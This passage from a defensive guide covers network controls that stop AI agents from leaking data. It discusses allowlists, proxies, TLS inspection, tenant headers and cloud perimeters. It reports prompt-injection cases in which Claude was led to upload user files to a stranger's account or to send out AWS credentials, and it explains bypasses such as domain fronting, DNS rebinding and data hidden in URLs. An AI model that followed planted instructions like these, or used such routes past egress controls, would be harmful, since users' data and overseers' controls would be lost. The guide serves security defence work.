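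Such applications often use encrypted DNS. The policy fails when the encrypted query goes to somebody else's resolver, which will answer for any name. Encryption itself does not cause this failure. It hides queries and protects against forged replies, and CISA recommends it between a company's machines and its own resolver, as do Rose and colleagues.

Most of these lookups are easy to block. Traditional DNS uses port 53, and two of the encrypted forms, DNS over TLS and DNS over QUIC, use port 853. A firewall can close both ports to every machine except the approved resolver. DNS over HTTPS (DoH) uses port 443, as ordinary web traffic does, so closing that port would also cut off the web.

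CISA suggests blocking well-known DoH providers and considering decryption at a proxy, which can recognise DoH lookups to any server. Rose and colleagues add that the company's resolver can refuse to look up the names of known DoH servers. A blocklist of known providers misses new servers.

This advice is mainly for office networks, where people need most of the web. An agent under default deny is easier to handle. If its container can reach only approved addresses, it can't contact an outside DoH server, even an unknown one, unless that server shares an address with an approved service.

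CISA also advises agencies to consider tools that automatically undo unauthorised changes to DNS settings. These are useful when somebody has misconfigured a machine. But an agent with a shell may change the settings and send a query before the tool restores them, so enforcement has to happen at the firewall.

### The five test uploads

The table assumes that the company has approved files.example by its exact name and has blocked lookups through other resolvers.

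| Test upload | DNS allowlist alone | With name-aware address rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved file-sharing site | Blocks it if the program has to look up the name | Also blocks a direct connection, unless the site shares a permitted address |
| 2. Company's account at the approved service | Allows it | Allows it |
| 3. Stranger's account at the same service | Allows it | Allows it |
| 4. Unapproved API, through a tool server outside the sandbox | Blocks it only if the tool server uses the filtered resolver | Blocks it only if the rules also cover the tool server |
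| 5. Hosted agent | Has no effect | Has no effect |

Uploads 2 and 3 produce the same query, so no resolver can tell them apart. Some services, however, give each customer a separate host name. For those services, a rule that allows only the company's exact host name would block the stranger's account, but a wildcard for the whole service would allow it.

The result for upload 4 depends on how widely the company applies the policy. In Kubernetes, a network policy covers only the pods it selects, so tool servers need one of their own. Narasimha puts them under default deny as well. On a laptop, the company could enforce the allowlist for the whole machine, which would cover a separately launched tool server. But the employee's browser and email would then be limited to the agent's short list, and few employees would put up with that for long. Moving the agent and its tool servers to a separate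 virtual machine with its own resolver avoids the conflict.

In upload 5, the vendor's computers look up the name, so the query never reaches the company's resolver. CISA warns agencies that they may have limited control over DNS in software that a provider hosts for them. The company has to rely on whatever restrictions the vendor offers, or limit which files the hosted agent can read.

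## Forward proxies: deciding by host, method and path

Unlike a resolver, which is no longer involved once it returns an address, a forward proxy stays on the path for the whole connection, so it can block an upload even after the lookup has succeeded. The more of the connection it reads, the more precisely it can block uploads.

A program using an ordinary forward proxy sends the proxy a request with a host name, such as files.example, and a port. If the rules permit the name, the proxy looks it up, opens the connection and copies bytes in both directions. The agent's container then needs no DNS access, and removing that access closes the leak through DNS queries, provided the proxy checks each name before looking it up.

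### Three designs

The simplest proxy reads only the requested host name. Claude Code's sandbox includes one, and as of May 2026 Anthropic stated that this proxy doesn't terminate TLS. A company can use such a proxy without installing any certificates.

A firewall that filters on SNI makes much the same comparison, but the program doesn't need a proxy setting. The network routes the program's packets through the firewall, which reads the host name in the client hello.

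A TLS-terminating proxy decrypts the connection and reads the HTTP requests inside it, so it can, for example, allow a GET to a host but refuse a POST to the same host.

| Design | What it reads | What it can refuse | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy that reads the requested host name | Host name and port | A connection to an unapproved host | A download and an upload at the same host |
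| Firewall that reads the SNI | IP address, port and the host name in the client hello | A connection that states an unapproved name, or none | A download and an upload at the same host |
| TLS-terminating proxy | All of the above, plus method, path, headers and body | A single request to an approved host | Two accounts that use the same path, unless it also checks the credential |

### SNI filtering in front of a hosted browser

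AgentCore Browser is a browser that AWS runs for customers' agents. An April 2026 AWS guide, reposted by HKU SPACE, explains how to restrict the browser with AWS Network Firewall. When an agent asks the browser to open a page, the connection goes through these steps.

1. The browser opens an HTTPS connection from a private part of the customer's cloud network, which has no direct route to the internet.
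2. The network's routes send the packets through a gateway, which replaces the private address with a public one, and then to the firewall.
3. The firewall lets the two sides complete the TCP handshake, the exchange of packets that opens a connection. The client sends its hello only after this, so a firewall that blocked the handshake would never see a host name.
4. The firewall reads the SNI and compares it with the allowlist.
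5. If the name is on the list, the firewall forwards the hello and the page loads. Otherwise it drops the packets, and the browser usually waits until it times out.

Because of step 3, the operator of an unapproved server can see that somebody at the company's public address tried to connect. The server doesn't receive the request, so this reveals very little.

A more serious gap can appear when several private networks share one firewall. By default, the domain rules cover only traffic from the network where the firewall is deployed, so traffic from the others bypasses them until the administrator adds those networks' address ranges to the rules.

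Some approved pages load images and scripts from other domains. AWS's documentation site, for example, uses cloudfront.net, and the guide suggests adding such domains if pages don't display properly. But cloudfront.net is a content delivery network that any AWS customer can use, so it would be safer to add only the host names the page needs.

AWS also offers ready-made domain categories, such as "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which work from the SNI without decryption. With them, a company doesn't have to find every new site itself. But a rule that allows the AI category would also allow AI services the company hasn't approved.

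### When the stated name isn't the host that answers

An SNI firewall checks a name supplied by the client against a list, then forwards packets to an address the client also supplied. The SNI field doesn't guarantee that the name matches the address. According to the guide that HKU SPACE reposted, a client could bypass the domain filter by misstating the name. Name-aware address rules prevent most such mismatches.

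A proxy that reads the requested host name avoids this mismatch because it looks up the address itself, but it can still miss a mismatch inside the connection. Large providers serve many sites from the same machines and may choose between them using the host name in the encrypted HTTP request. In domain fronting, that name differs from the one the proxy checked, so the request may reach a different site.

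Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use domain fronting or similar techniques to reach hosts outside the allowlist. For customers who need a stronger guarantee, it recommends a custom proxy that terminates TLS. As of May 2026, it was also working on stronger controls. Some providers refuse requests in which the hostname in the TLS handshake differs from the one in the HTTP Host header, but a company would have to check this for every provider on its allowlist.

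After decryption, a proxy can compare the outer name with the one in the request and refuse any mismatch. It can also check the server's certificate. According to AWS, when TLS inspection is on, AWS Network Firewall makes separate connections to the client and the server, validates the server's certificate and checks that it matches the SNI. An unrelated server fails this check because it normally can't obtain a valid certificate for the approved name. A fronted request passes because the provider holds a certificate for that name, so the proxy must also compare the names.

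The order of these checks also matters. AWS's firewall originally connected to the server before reading the SNI, so even forbidden servers received a connection. With an option called session holding, the firewall connects only after the SNI has passed the rules. However, a rule about the host name inside the request then applies only if no SNI rule has already allowed the traffic. A company that relies on the host name rule to catch domain fronting should test it with session holding on.

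With Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), a firewall that filters by SNI can see only the provider's public name. As of February 2026, AWS's firewall reset a connection if ECH prevented it from reading the SNI, even with TLS inspection on. Resetting the connection is safer than letting it through, but it also blocks legitimate uploads unless the client retries without ECH.

A domain's owner can also return a harmless address when the proxy checks the name and a different one when the proxy connects. This is called DNS rebinding, and its usual aim is to reach a machine inside the company's network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, says Codex's local proxy guards against this by looking up each name before allowing it and refusing names that lead to private addresses or whose lookup fails. OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it. For a complete fix,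 the proxy would have to connect to the exact address that passed the check.

Redirects raise a similar problem, because an approved site may reply by sending the client to an unapproved one. Gend's *AI agent link safety*, a secondary account of OpenAI's link checks, gives this as one reason lists of trusted sites are not enough.

A proxy on the path normally catches a redirect to a different address, because the client has to make a new request to follow it. A redirect can get past the check when a web-fetching tool does the checking itself and checks only the original address. The tool should either check each new address or stop and return it for a separate decision.

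### Repaired defects in Claude Code's host check

A host check can also fail because of a bug, even when the company's list is correct. Developers have fixed two such bugs in Claude Code's sandbox.

Anthropic's sandbox software didn't properly enforce its network limits if the policy contained no allowed domains, according to an advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025). A company that left the list empty to block all traffic could therefore end up allowing it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a fix came out on 26 November 2025, about five weeks after the sandbox became generally available.

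The advisory rated the defect as low severity, at 2.3 out of 10. But the researcher Aonan Guan pointed out that the advisory named a software library most Claude Code users had never heard of, so affected teams could not tell from it that their sandbox had effectively been off. The fix in code is to treat "nothing is allowed" and "no policy exists" as different settings. A company could have found the problem itself by attempting a forbidden connection.

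Guan reported the other defect, in which two components could interpret the same host name differently, so that one approved the name it read and the other connected to a different host. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said its staff had already found the problem and shipped a fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Guan says the defect lasted until version 2.1.90. He also objected that Anthropic hadn't given it a CVE number, the identifier security teams use to track known flaws. The general fix is to reject malformed names, interpret each name once, and use that result for both the check and the connection.

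Claude Code's separate tool for reading web pages had a related problem. GitLab (2026) reported in a February advisory that the tool's check for trusted domains compared only part of each name, so an untrusted domain could pass. Anthropic has fixed this too. Three host name checks in one product were wrong in different ways, which is a good reason to have a second layer, such as a firewall that doesn't share the same code.

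### Rules for methods and paths

Codex's cloud version can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which is useful mainly because its preset list of allowed domains is so broad. As of May 2026, OpenAI's list of common development domains had about 70 entries, including github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org, where anybody can open an account. If the list were the only restriction, an agent could upload a file to a stranger's account on one of these sites. The method limit makes the proxy refuse uploads by POST or PUT while still letting the agent download code.

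Because TLS encrypts the method, a proxy has to terminate TLS to enforce this limit on HTTPS traffic.

Method rules can also block legitimate reads. Git sends a POST request when it fetches code over HTTPS, and many search services accept queries by POST. A company that needs these operations has to allow POST for certain paths. Git uses different paths for fetching and pushing, so a proxy can allow fetches and refuse pushes.

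A WebSocket, a connection that carries data in both directions, usually begins with a GET request. If the proxy checks only the method of that request, the agent can send data freely afterwards. The proxy should refuse WebSockets unless the company has approved them for that service.

Path rules matter most where many people publish on one host. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316 claude-code* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code's web-reading tool, which had approved all of huggingface.co, a site where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker could therefore control some of the approved pages, and requests to read those pages could carry data out. Version 2.1.163 fixed the problem. The general fix is to approve only the paths the agent needs, or to ask the user about each new one.

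OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, also filters by program. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026), its proxy blocks every destination that the policy doesn't list and lets only named programs contact each listed one. If a company allows its Git client to contact the code host, the proxy still refuses a script that tries to contact the same host. For web APIs, OpenShell can also decrypt the traffic and apply rules to each method and path. It logs the destination, port, program and reason for each refusal.

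NVIDIA's page is promotional and gives no test results. Rules for individual programs also restrict the agent less when those programs can do more. A rule for a program built for one service limits the agent considerably, but a rule for the Python interpreter covers any Python script the agent writes, so the method and path rules must then provide most of the restriction.

### Data in the address itself

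Under a read-only rule, an agent can still send data in the URL of a GET request. The HTTP standard recommends that software support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes. At that length, sending a forty-megabyte customer list would take at least 5,000 requests, which a rate limit could stop, but an API key fits easily in one request.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the same problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI addresses this by letting the agent load a page automatically only if its exact address is already public.

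Gend describes the check as a comparison with an index of the web that OpenAI keeps separate from users' conversations. If the full address is in the index, the agent can load the page. The address existed before the agent asked for it, so the agent can't have just built it from the user's secrets. An address that isn't in the index may still be harmless, but the agent doesn't load it automatically. OpenAI says its system then either shows the user what the request would transmit and asks for approval, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

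Suppose an agent tries to open a public page about shipping rates. The page's normal address is in the index, so the page loads. If planted text causes the agent to add a customer's name to the address, the new address no longer matches the index, even though the host and path are the same. An allowlist of domains would allow both requests.

The check depends on what the index contains. Some sites ask OpenAI not to index them, and OpenAI requires confirmation for every link to those sites. New pages and personalised links will also be missing from the index. Users may find frequent warnings a nuisance and start approving them without reading them.

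An agent can leak information even through public addresses, by choosing which one to load. Each choice among 1,024 public pages can convey ten bits. At that rate, sending the forty-megabyte list would take about 32 million page loads, which is impractical, but sending a 128-bit key would take only 13. A limit on automatic page loads would make this harder. The check also can't establish that a page is safe to read, because a public page may contain planted instructions.

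A check of this kind protects only the applications that include it. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, reports that OpenAI added its first version in December 2023. That version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, and the researcher also found ways to bypass it. A company's proxy covers every program whose traffic passes through it, but few companies have an index of the web to check addresses against. For an agent that reads a known set of pages, a list of exact addresses would serve much the same purpose.

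### The costs of decryption

To use method rules, path rules or exact-address checks on HTTPS traffic, a company has to make the agent's programs trust the authority that signs the proxy's certificates. Installing that authority's certificate in the operating system isn't always enough, because browsers and programming languages may keep their own lists of trusted authorities.

Agents' browsers also need the right certificate to make HTTPS connections to any service that uses a private certificate authority, and without it every such connection fails. HKU SPACE's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) reposts an AWS announcement from May that AgentCore Browser had begun supporting custom root certificates.

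A developer, or the agent itself, may respond to such an error by turning off the program's certificate checks. The program then works, but an impostor can pose as the proxy or the destination. The company should install the certificate before the agent starts and treat any attempt to turn off verification as a fault. The proxy must also validate the real server's certificate, because the program can no longer check it.

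Some programs refuse the proxy's certificate even after the company installs it. They may accept only a particular certificate for their service, a practice called pinning, or use their own certificate to identify themselves to the server. The company then has to block the program or exempt its destination from decryption. If it exempts the destination, the proxy can check only the host name there, not the method or path. If the proxy can't decrypt QUIC, a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP, the firewall should block it, and browsers will normally fall back to ordinary TLS.

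The biggest drawback is that the proxy can read everything it decrypts, including passwords, session tokens and customers' data, some of which may end up in its logs. Anyone who steals the signing key could also impersonate other sites to every machine that trusts the proxy's certificate authority. A company can limit the damage by using a separate certificate authority for its agents, trusting it only inside their containers, and keeping credentials and request bodies out of the logs.

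Decryption can also reduce the number of secrets the agent holds. In Strands Box, the AWS sandbox from October 2026, the agent has only placeholders for the API keys the company has configured. Help Net Security explains that the network gateway replaces each placeholder with the real key in outgoing requests. If the agent leaks its placeholders, they won't work elsewhere. Somebody who breaks into the gateway could still get the real keys, but one gateway is easier to protect than every program the agent runs.

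A proxy that handles HTTP can also return an error that gives the reason for a refusal. In an AWS example, an agent is allowed to post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait. If an SNI firewall caused an unexplained timeout instead, the agent might keep retrying or look for another service.

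### The five test uploads

For this test, the company has approved files.example and blocked every direct route around the proxy or firewall. The TLS-terminating proxy also has a rule allowing uploads to the company's folder on files.example.

| Test upload | Host-name proxy or SNI firewall | TLS-terminating proxy with method and path rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unapproved file-sharing site | Blocks it, unless the stated name hides the real host | Blocks it, and can also catch mismatched names |
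| 2. Company's account at the approved service | Allows it | Allows it |
| 3. Stranger's account at the same service | Allows it, unless each account has its own host name | Blocks it only if the host name or path identifies the account |
| 4. Unapproved API, through a tool server outside the sandbox | Blocks it only if the tool server's traffic takes the same route | The same |
| 5. Hosted agent | Has no effect | Has no effect |

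A strict read-only rule would change the results for uploads 2 and 3. It would block uploads to the company's own account as well as the stranger's, so it suits an agent that only needs to read. If the service puts each customer's name in the path, the company can allow uploads to its own path and refuse the rest. If only the credential differs between customers, the proxy also has to check whose credential the request carries.

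Controlling upload 4 requires changing the network's routes, because it bypasses even a proxy that can read every request it receives. If the tool server runs on another machine, that machine's traffic has to pass through a proxy too.

Upload 5 can pass through a proxy only if the vendor provides one. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a similar feature for agents that run in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service, an outbound policy with two modes. In audit mode, the customer can see which destinations the agent contacts, but upload 5 would still go through. In enforced mode, the service allows or denies each destination according to the policy.

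## Approved services and unapproved accounts

Cloud services tend to serve all their customers from the same host names, so a company that allowlists files.example to use its own account also allows every other account on that service. Because of this tenant problem, a DNS allowlist or host-name proxy that allows test upload 2 usually also allows test upload 3.

Google's *Block access to consumer accounts* gives the same reason why filtering by web address can't keep personal Gmail accounts off an office network.

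A proxy that terminates TLS can read more of the request, but how much this helps depends on the service.

| Type of service | What uploads 2 and 3 can share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Object storage, such as Amazon S3 | Regional host name and method | The name of the bucket, the container that holds the files |
| Code hosting, such as GitHub | Host name and method | For a push, the owner's name in the path; for some API requests, only the token |
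| Model API, such as Anthropic's | Host name, method and path | Only the key or token |

A bucket's name doesn't prove who owns it, since a stranger can choose a name that resembles the company's. The company therefore needs a list of its own buckets, or a rule that makes AWS check the owner.

Many model APIs store files, which is easy to overlook because people think of them as places to send questions. An agent can't work without its model, so the model's domain is likely to be on the allowlist from the first day.

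### Files that reached another Claude account

Anthropic's Files API stores files that customers want Claude to use. In October 2025, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that planted text could make Claude upload a user's data through this API with another customer's key, which put the file in that customer's account. The upload came from Claude's code interpreter, which runs code in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The sandbox allowed the connection because Anthropic's API was an approved destination. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, a single upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, so the forty-megabyte customer list would have needed two uploads.

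Rehberger reported this on 25 October through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report, saying it described a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability. After he published his findings, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope after all.

The classification affects who has to fix the problem. A model safety issue calls for training Claude to refuse, while a security vulnerability calls for changing the sandbox. Claude did refuse some of Rehberger's later attempts before he found a version it followed. The sandbox at that point had no rule that could distinguish one customer's key from another's.

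In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work that runs on the user's computer. Within days, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the same gap in Cowork, as Willison noted on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) quotes PromptArmor's complaint that Anthropic had "acknowledged but not remediated" the earlier flaw.

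At the time, Anthropic advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and that an agent for non-technical users shouldn't depend on those users to recognise an attack. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed plans to update Cowork's virtual machine by 16 January. PromptArmor's demonstration worked on Claude Haiku and on Opus 4.5, which was known to resist planted instructions better, so switching to the stronger model wouldn't have fixed the vulnerability.

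### The repair in Cowork

Anthropic described its fix in May 2026. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. A request to Anthropic's API now goes through these steps.

1. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain. The VM receives a session token, which has fewer permissions and which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own login.
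2. When code in the VM contacts the API, a proxy in the VM intercepts the request.
3. The proxy compares the request's credential with the session token and rejects the request if they differ.
4. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from somewhere else.
5. A request that passes goes on to the API.

The proxy allows Upload 2 because it carries the session token, and blocks Upload 3 because it carries a stranger's key. It doesn't need a list of approved accounts or the reason for the upload.

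Anthropic put this check in the VM because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The stranger's key is valid and the stranger is entitled to upload files to their own account, so the request is wrong only because it came from Cowork.

A proxy in the VM would probably not survive if the agent gained full control of the VM's operating system. Anthropic says that only two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms would, because those two operate outside the operating system. A second check on the company's own network would still work, provided the VM's traffic passes through it.

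The repair also covers only requests from the VM to Anthropic's API. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch bypass its network egress controls, and recommends disabling web search unless the company needs it. Anthropic has moved local tool servers out of the VM, so this proxy doesn't stop test upload 4.

### What approving a domain permits

Anthropic concluded from the Cowork case that an entry on an allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant". On this view, every function an agent can reach through an approved domain is a possible route for an attack. Allowing access to the API so that Claude could answer questions had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

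The conclusion fits the Hugging Face flaw in Claude Code's web-reading tool, where approving one host had approved pages that anybody could publish, but in some respects it doesn't go far enough. A provider can add functions long after a company approves its domain, so the same entry may permit more each year without anybody editing the list. An agent can also contact an unapproved service through an approved one, if the approved service will download a file from any address a customer gives it. Step 4 of the Cowork repair closes a gap of this kind.

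"Every function" is too broad if taken literally. A documentation site without accounts or forms gives an agent few ways to send data out, other than putting it in the web address. A stranger can't receive files through an account on a server where the company is the only customer. Rules about methods, paths and credentials also narrow what an allowlist entry permits. For example, Cowork still has to approve Anthropic's API, but the agent can now use it only with its own session.

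A company can start with the operations an agent needs and approve only those, since a large service may have hundreds of functions and auditing them all would take a long time. It should also test the restrictions with a second account it owns at the same service. Testing with an unapproved domain wouldn't have exposed the Cowork gap, because Anthropic's proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad.

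### Tenant restriction headers

A cloud service can identify the account behind each request, but it usually can't tell whether the request came from a particular company's agent. The company's proxy has the opposite problem, because it handles only that company's traffic but may not be able to match a key to an account. A tenant restriction header combines the two kinds of information. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* described this procedure for Claude:

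1. The company's proxy terminates TLS on a request to Claude.
2. It adds a header with the identifiers of the organisations that the company has approved.
3. Anthropic's server works out which organisation the request's key or login belongs to.
4. If that organisation isn't in the header, the server refuses the request.

The feature is available to Enterprise customers and to organisations that use Anthropic's developer console. It applies to API keys as well as web logins, so it can block upload 3, which involves no sign-in. It would also block an upload like the one from Cowork if the VM's traffic went through the company's proxy. Uploads from the code interpreter would still get through, because that traffic starts on Anthropic's servers and doesn't pass through the customer's proxy.

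The proxy has to replace any copy of the header that the client sent. If it only adds its own copy, a client that supplies its own list could get past the restriction. Anthropic's instructions for Claude for Government, as of August 2026, warn that this mistake may go unnoticed because the proxy will still handle ordinary traffic normally.

The same instructions include a test for this. The administrator temporarily sets the proxy's list to an organisation the company doesn't own, then has a test client send the company's real identifier. The server should refuse the request, because the proxy should have replaced the client's identifier with its own list.

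The service rejects a malformed header, so most configuration errors cause visible failures. But if the header is missing, no restriction applies, and a laptop on a hotel network or an agent with a direct route to the internet can reach any account. The firewall rules that force an agent's traffic through the proxy are therefore as necessary here as they are for a domain allowlist.

These headers work only at services that support them. Entra Diff is an independent site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. In September 2026, its page *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) listed headers for ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox. Microsoft's Global Secure Access, a cloud service that relays a company's traffic, can add them on its own servers. Entra Diff's *How to configure custom HTTP headers in Global Secure Access* (2026) explains that users can't remove or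 change them on their devices. A service that doesn't support a header normally ignores it, so the company has to rely on path rules or keep the service off the allowlist.

### Restrictions that apply at sign-in

Google's header lists the Workspace domains whose accounts may sign in from the company's network. The proxy adds it to all traffic for google.com and its subdomains, which requires TLS termination and a certificate on every device. Google says the method doesn't necessarily block anonymous access, because some services work without a login.

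Agents may use service accounts, which are accounts for programs. Google lets a company permit these by adding one value to the header, but that value identifies Google's service accounts in general. A company that needs to add it should test whether doing so also lets in service accounts from unrelated organisations.

Microsoft's version, tenant restrictions v2, works through Entra ID, the service that handles sign-ins for Microsoft's business products. It can work with a company's proxy, according to Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* (August 2026 edition for Azure in China).

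1. The company writes a policy in Entra ID that blocks accounts from other organisations, with exceptions for partners.
2. Its proxy decrypts requests to Microsoft's sign-in domains and adds a header that identifies the company and its policy.
3. The agent's program tries to sign in to a stranger's tenant.
4. Entra ID looks up the policy and refuses the sign-in, so the program doesn't get the token it would need for an upload.

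The header stays short because the policy is stored in Entra ID. In version 1, the header listed the permitted tenants, so its maximum length limited how many a company could add.

This arrangement is weak because the proxy adds its header only to the sign-in request, not to the upload, which goes to another service such as SharePoint. If the agent already has a token obtained elsewhere, it can skip the sign-in and upload the file.

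Microsoft offers two partial fixes. The first lets company-managed Windows devices also apply the policy when a program accesses SharePoint, Exchange or other Microsoft services. It was still in preview in August and didn't cover Chrome, Firefox or .NET programs such as PowerShell, some of which an agent may well use. The second is to block those programs from Microsoft's services, which also stops any legitimate work they do there.

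Global Secure Access offers the other fix, for Microsoft Graph, the API that programs use to reach Microsoft's mail, files and other services. Entra Diff's *Universal Tenant Restrictions* (2026) reported in July that tenant restrictions block a Graph token that somebody obtained outside the company's protected network and copied to a work device.

Neither fix covers a copied token for a third-party application such as Slack. Consumer OneDrive doesn't support tenant restrictions v2, so Microsoft suggests blocking its domain at the proxy.

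Tenant restrictions v2 also leaves a gap in logging. When it blocks a service principal, an identity that a program uses in Entra ID, the sign-in record appears only in the tenant that received the request. In upload 3 that tenant belongs to the stranger, so the company needs its proxy's logs to find out about the attempt.

### Limiting storage to the company's own resources

AWS can check who owns a storage bucket in its cloud before accepting a file into it. AWS uses the term "data perimeter" for a set of rules that keep a company's identities, resources and networks together. Some of these rules apply to outgoing files.

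A VPC is a customer's private network inside AWS, and a VPC endpoint is a private connection from that network to a service such as S3. A VPC endpoint policy applies to the network, while a service control policy (SCP) applies to the identities in the company's AWS accounts, whichever network they use. AWS's *Perimeter implementation* explains that both policies can check which organisation owns the resource.

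The sample policy in AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* permits S3 requests only if the caller and the resource both belong to the company's organisation. It would therefore block an agent from uploading a customer list to a bucket owned by someone outside the organisation.

1. The agent's program sends the file through the company's S3 endpoint.
2. AWS uses the request's credential to identify the caller's organisation, and looks up the organisation that owns the bucket.
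3. The endpoint policy compares both with the company's organisation identifier.
4. The bucket's owner doesn't match, so AWS refuses the upload.

The two kinds of rule guard against different mistakes. The table is based on an endpoint policy that tests both the caller and the bucket, and an SCP that tests the bucket.

| Credential | Bucket | Endpoint policy | SCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Company's | Allows | Allows |
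| Company's | Stranger's | Blocks | Blocks |
| Stranger's | Stranger's | Blocks | Has no effect |

The last row is the Claude case. The endpoint policy can restrict somebody else's key because it applies to everything that passes through the connection, whereas an SCP limits only the company's own identities.

This approach doesn't require the company to decrypt anything, since AWS receives the request and performs the check. The company also doesn't have to list its buckets, and the rule covers new ones immediately. But the endpoint policy has no effect on traffic that takes another route. If the agent's network also has an ordinary internet connection, a request with a stranger's key can reach S3's public address, so the company should remove that connection or block S3 on it.

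Legitimate downloads can fail too, because other organisations own many of the buckets that hold software packages and public data. Exceptions for these buckets should allow only reading. AWS cautions, in *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, that a perimeter prevents broad unintended access but leaves finer decisions about access to the company. An agent could still put the customer list in a company bucket that the wrong department can read.

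### Proxies that supply the credential

Strands Box, the AWS sandbox, keeps API keys at a gateway that adds them to outgoing requests. This technique, called credential injection, can also control which account receives an upload, depending on how the gateway handles requests.

1. The agent's program sends an upload with no credential or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy terminates TLS and checks the host, method and path.
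3. It rejects the request if it contains any other credential.
4. It adds the company's key and forwards the request, so the file can only go to the company's account.

Companies that have a proxy hold their credentials mostly do so to keep keys from leaking, and it works well for that. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude sent the employee's AWS credentials to an outside server. If a proxy had held those credentials, Claude would have had no usable credentials to send.

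Protecting the key doesn't solve the tenant problem. A proxy that only fills in placeholders would pass a stranger's real key through unchanged, and upload 3 would succeed. Step 3 prevents this by rejecting the request. A proxy could instead replace the stranger's key with the company's, which would send the file safely to the company's own account, but a rejected request gives the security team a clear sign that something went wrong.

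To carry out step 3, the proxy has to check every place where a service accepts credentials, including headers, cookies and the web address. Some storage services issue pre-signed URLs, which contain a signature that lets anyone with the URL upload a file for a limited time, without a key or login. A proxy that checks only the usual header would miss this signature, so the proxy should also refuse pre-signed URLs that it didn't create.

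Adding the key can also involve more than inserting a string into the request. S3 normally requires a signature that the client calculates from the request and a secret key, so the proxy has to sign each request. Websites with interactive logins are even harder to handle this way, and a tenant restriction header usually works better for a browser.

The table compares the remedies by how the stranger's upload gets its authorisation. It assumes that the traffic passes through the control in question.

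| Remedy | New sign-in to the stranger's account | Key or token from elsewhere | Signed or anonymous upload link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sign-in header, added by a proxy | Blocks | Misses | Misses |
| Anthropic's header, checked on each request | Blocks | Blocks | Has no account to check if the request carries no credential |
| AWS endpoint policy for S3 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, because the bucket still belongs to a stranger |
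| Proxy that supplies the credential | Blocks if it also refuses other logins | Blocks if it rejects other credentials | Blocks if it recognises the link |

A proxy that holds keys creates its own risk, because any program that can reach it may be able to use the keys without seeing them. The company should therefore restrict each key to particular agents and operations, and use a read-only key where that is enough. Logs will be of limited help after a mistake. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result has misled an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call.

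### When the company's own account is public

An upload can reach the right account and still expose the data. Suppose an agent answers questions posted on the company's public code repository, and an attacker plants text in a question that gets the agent to include the customer list in its reply. The repository belongs to the company, the agent uses the company's key, and posting replies is its job, but anyone can read the reply. The list is also exposed if an agent puts it in the company's own storage folder and creates a link that anyone can open.

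Tenant controls don't stop an operation that makes data visible to outsiders if it runs through the company's own account. Microsoft doesn't apply tenant restrictions v2 when users sign in to their own organisation, and AWS's endpoint policy allows an upload when both the caller and the bucket belong to the company.

For stored files, the company can separate permission to upload from permission to publish. The agent's token might allow it to write files in a private folder but not to change their sharing settings, invite outsiders or make a repository public. The company can also turn off public links for the folders its agents use. On AWS, a resource control policy can restrict access to the company's resources so that only expected networks can reach them, according to AWS's list of perimeter controls. If an agent then makes a bucket public by mistake, outsiders still can't read it. These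 restrictions rarely interfere with normal work, because a company seldom needs to make files such as customer records public.

Public comments are harder to restrict because the company wants strangers to read them. The most reliable protection is to give the agent no access to customer data, but then it can't answer a question about somebody's order. The company could split the work between two agents, so that the one with access to customer records can reply only in private messages. If a single agent must do both, a person or an automated control has to check the content of its public replies.

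Checking the upload may not be enough. An agent can store a customer list privately and publish it later with a request that only changes a sharing setting. That request contains none of the list, so a filter that searches outgoing content for customer data will find nothing in it. To stop the leak, a control has to detect the change of setting and identify the file it affects.

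## Cloud access security brokers: deciding by activity and content

A cloud access security broker (CASB) keeps a catalogue of cloud services and the actions users take in them, so a company can write a rule such as "no uploads to personal storage accounts" without working out the hosts, methods and paths itself. Many CASBs also check sharing settings, so they can detect when an agent makes a stored file public.

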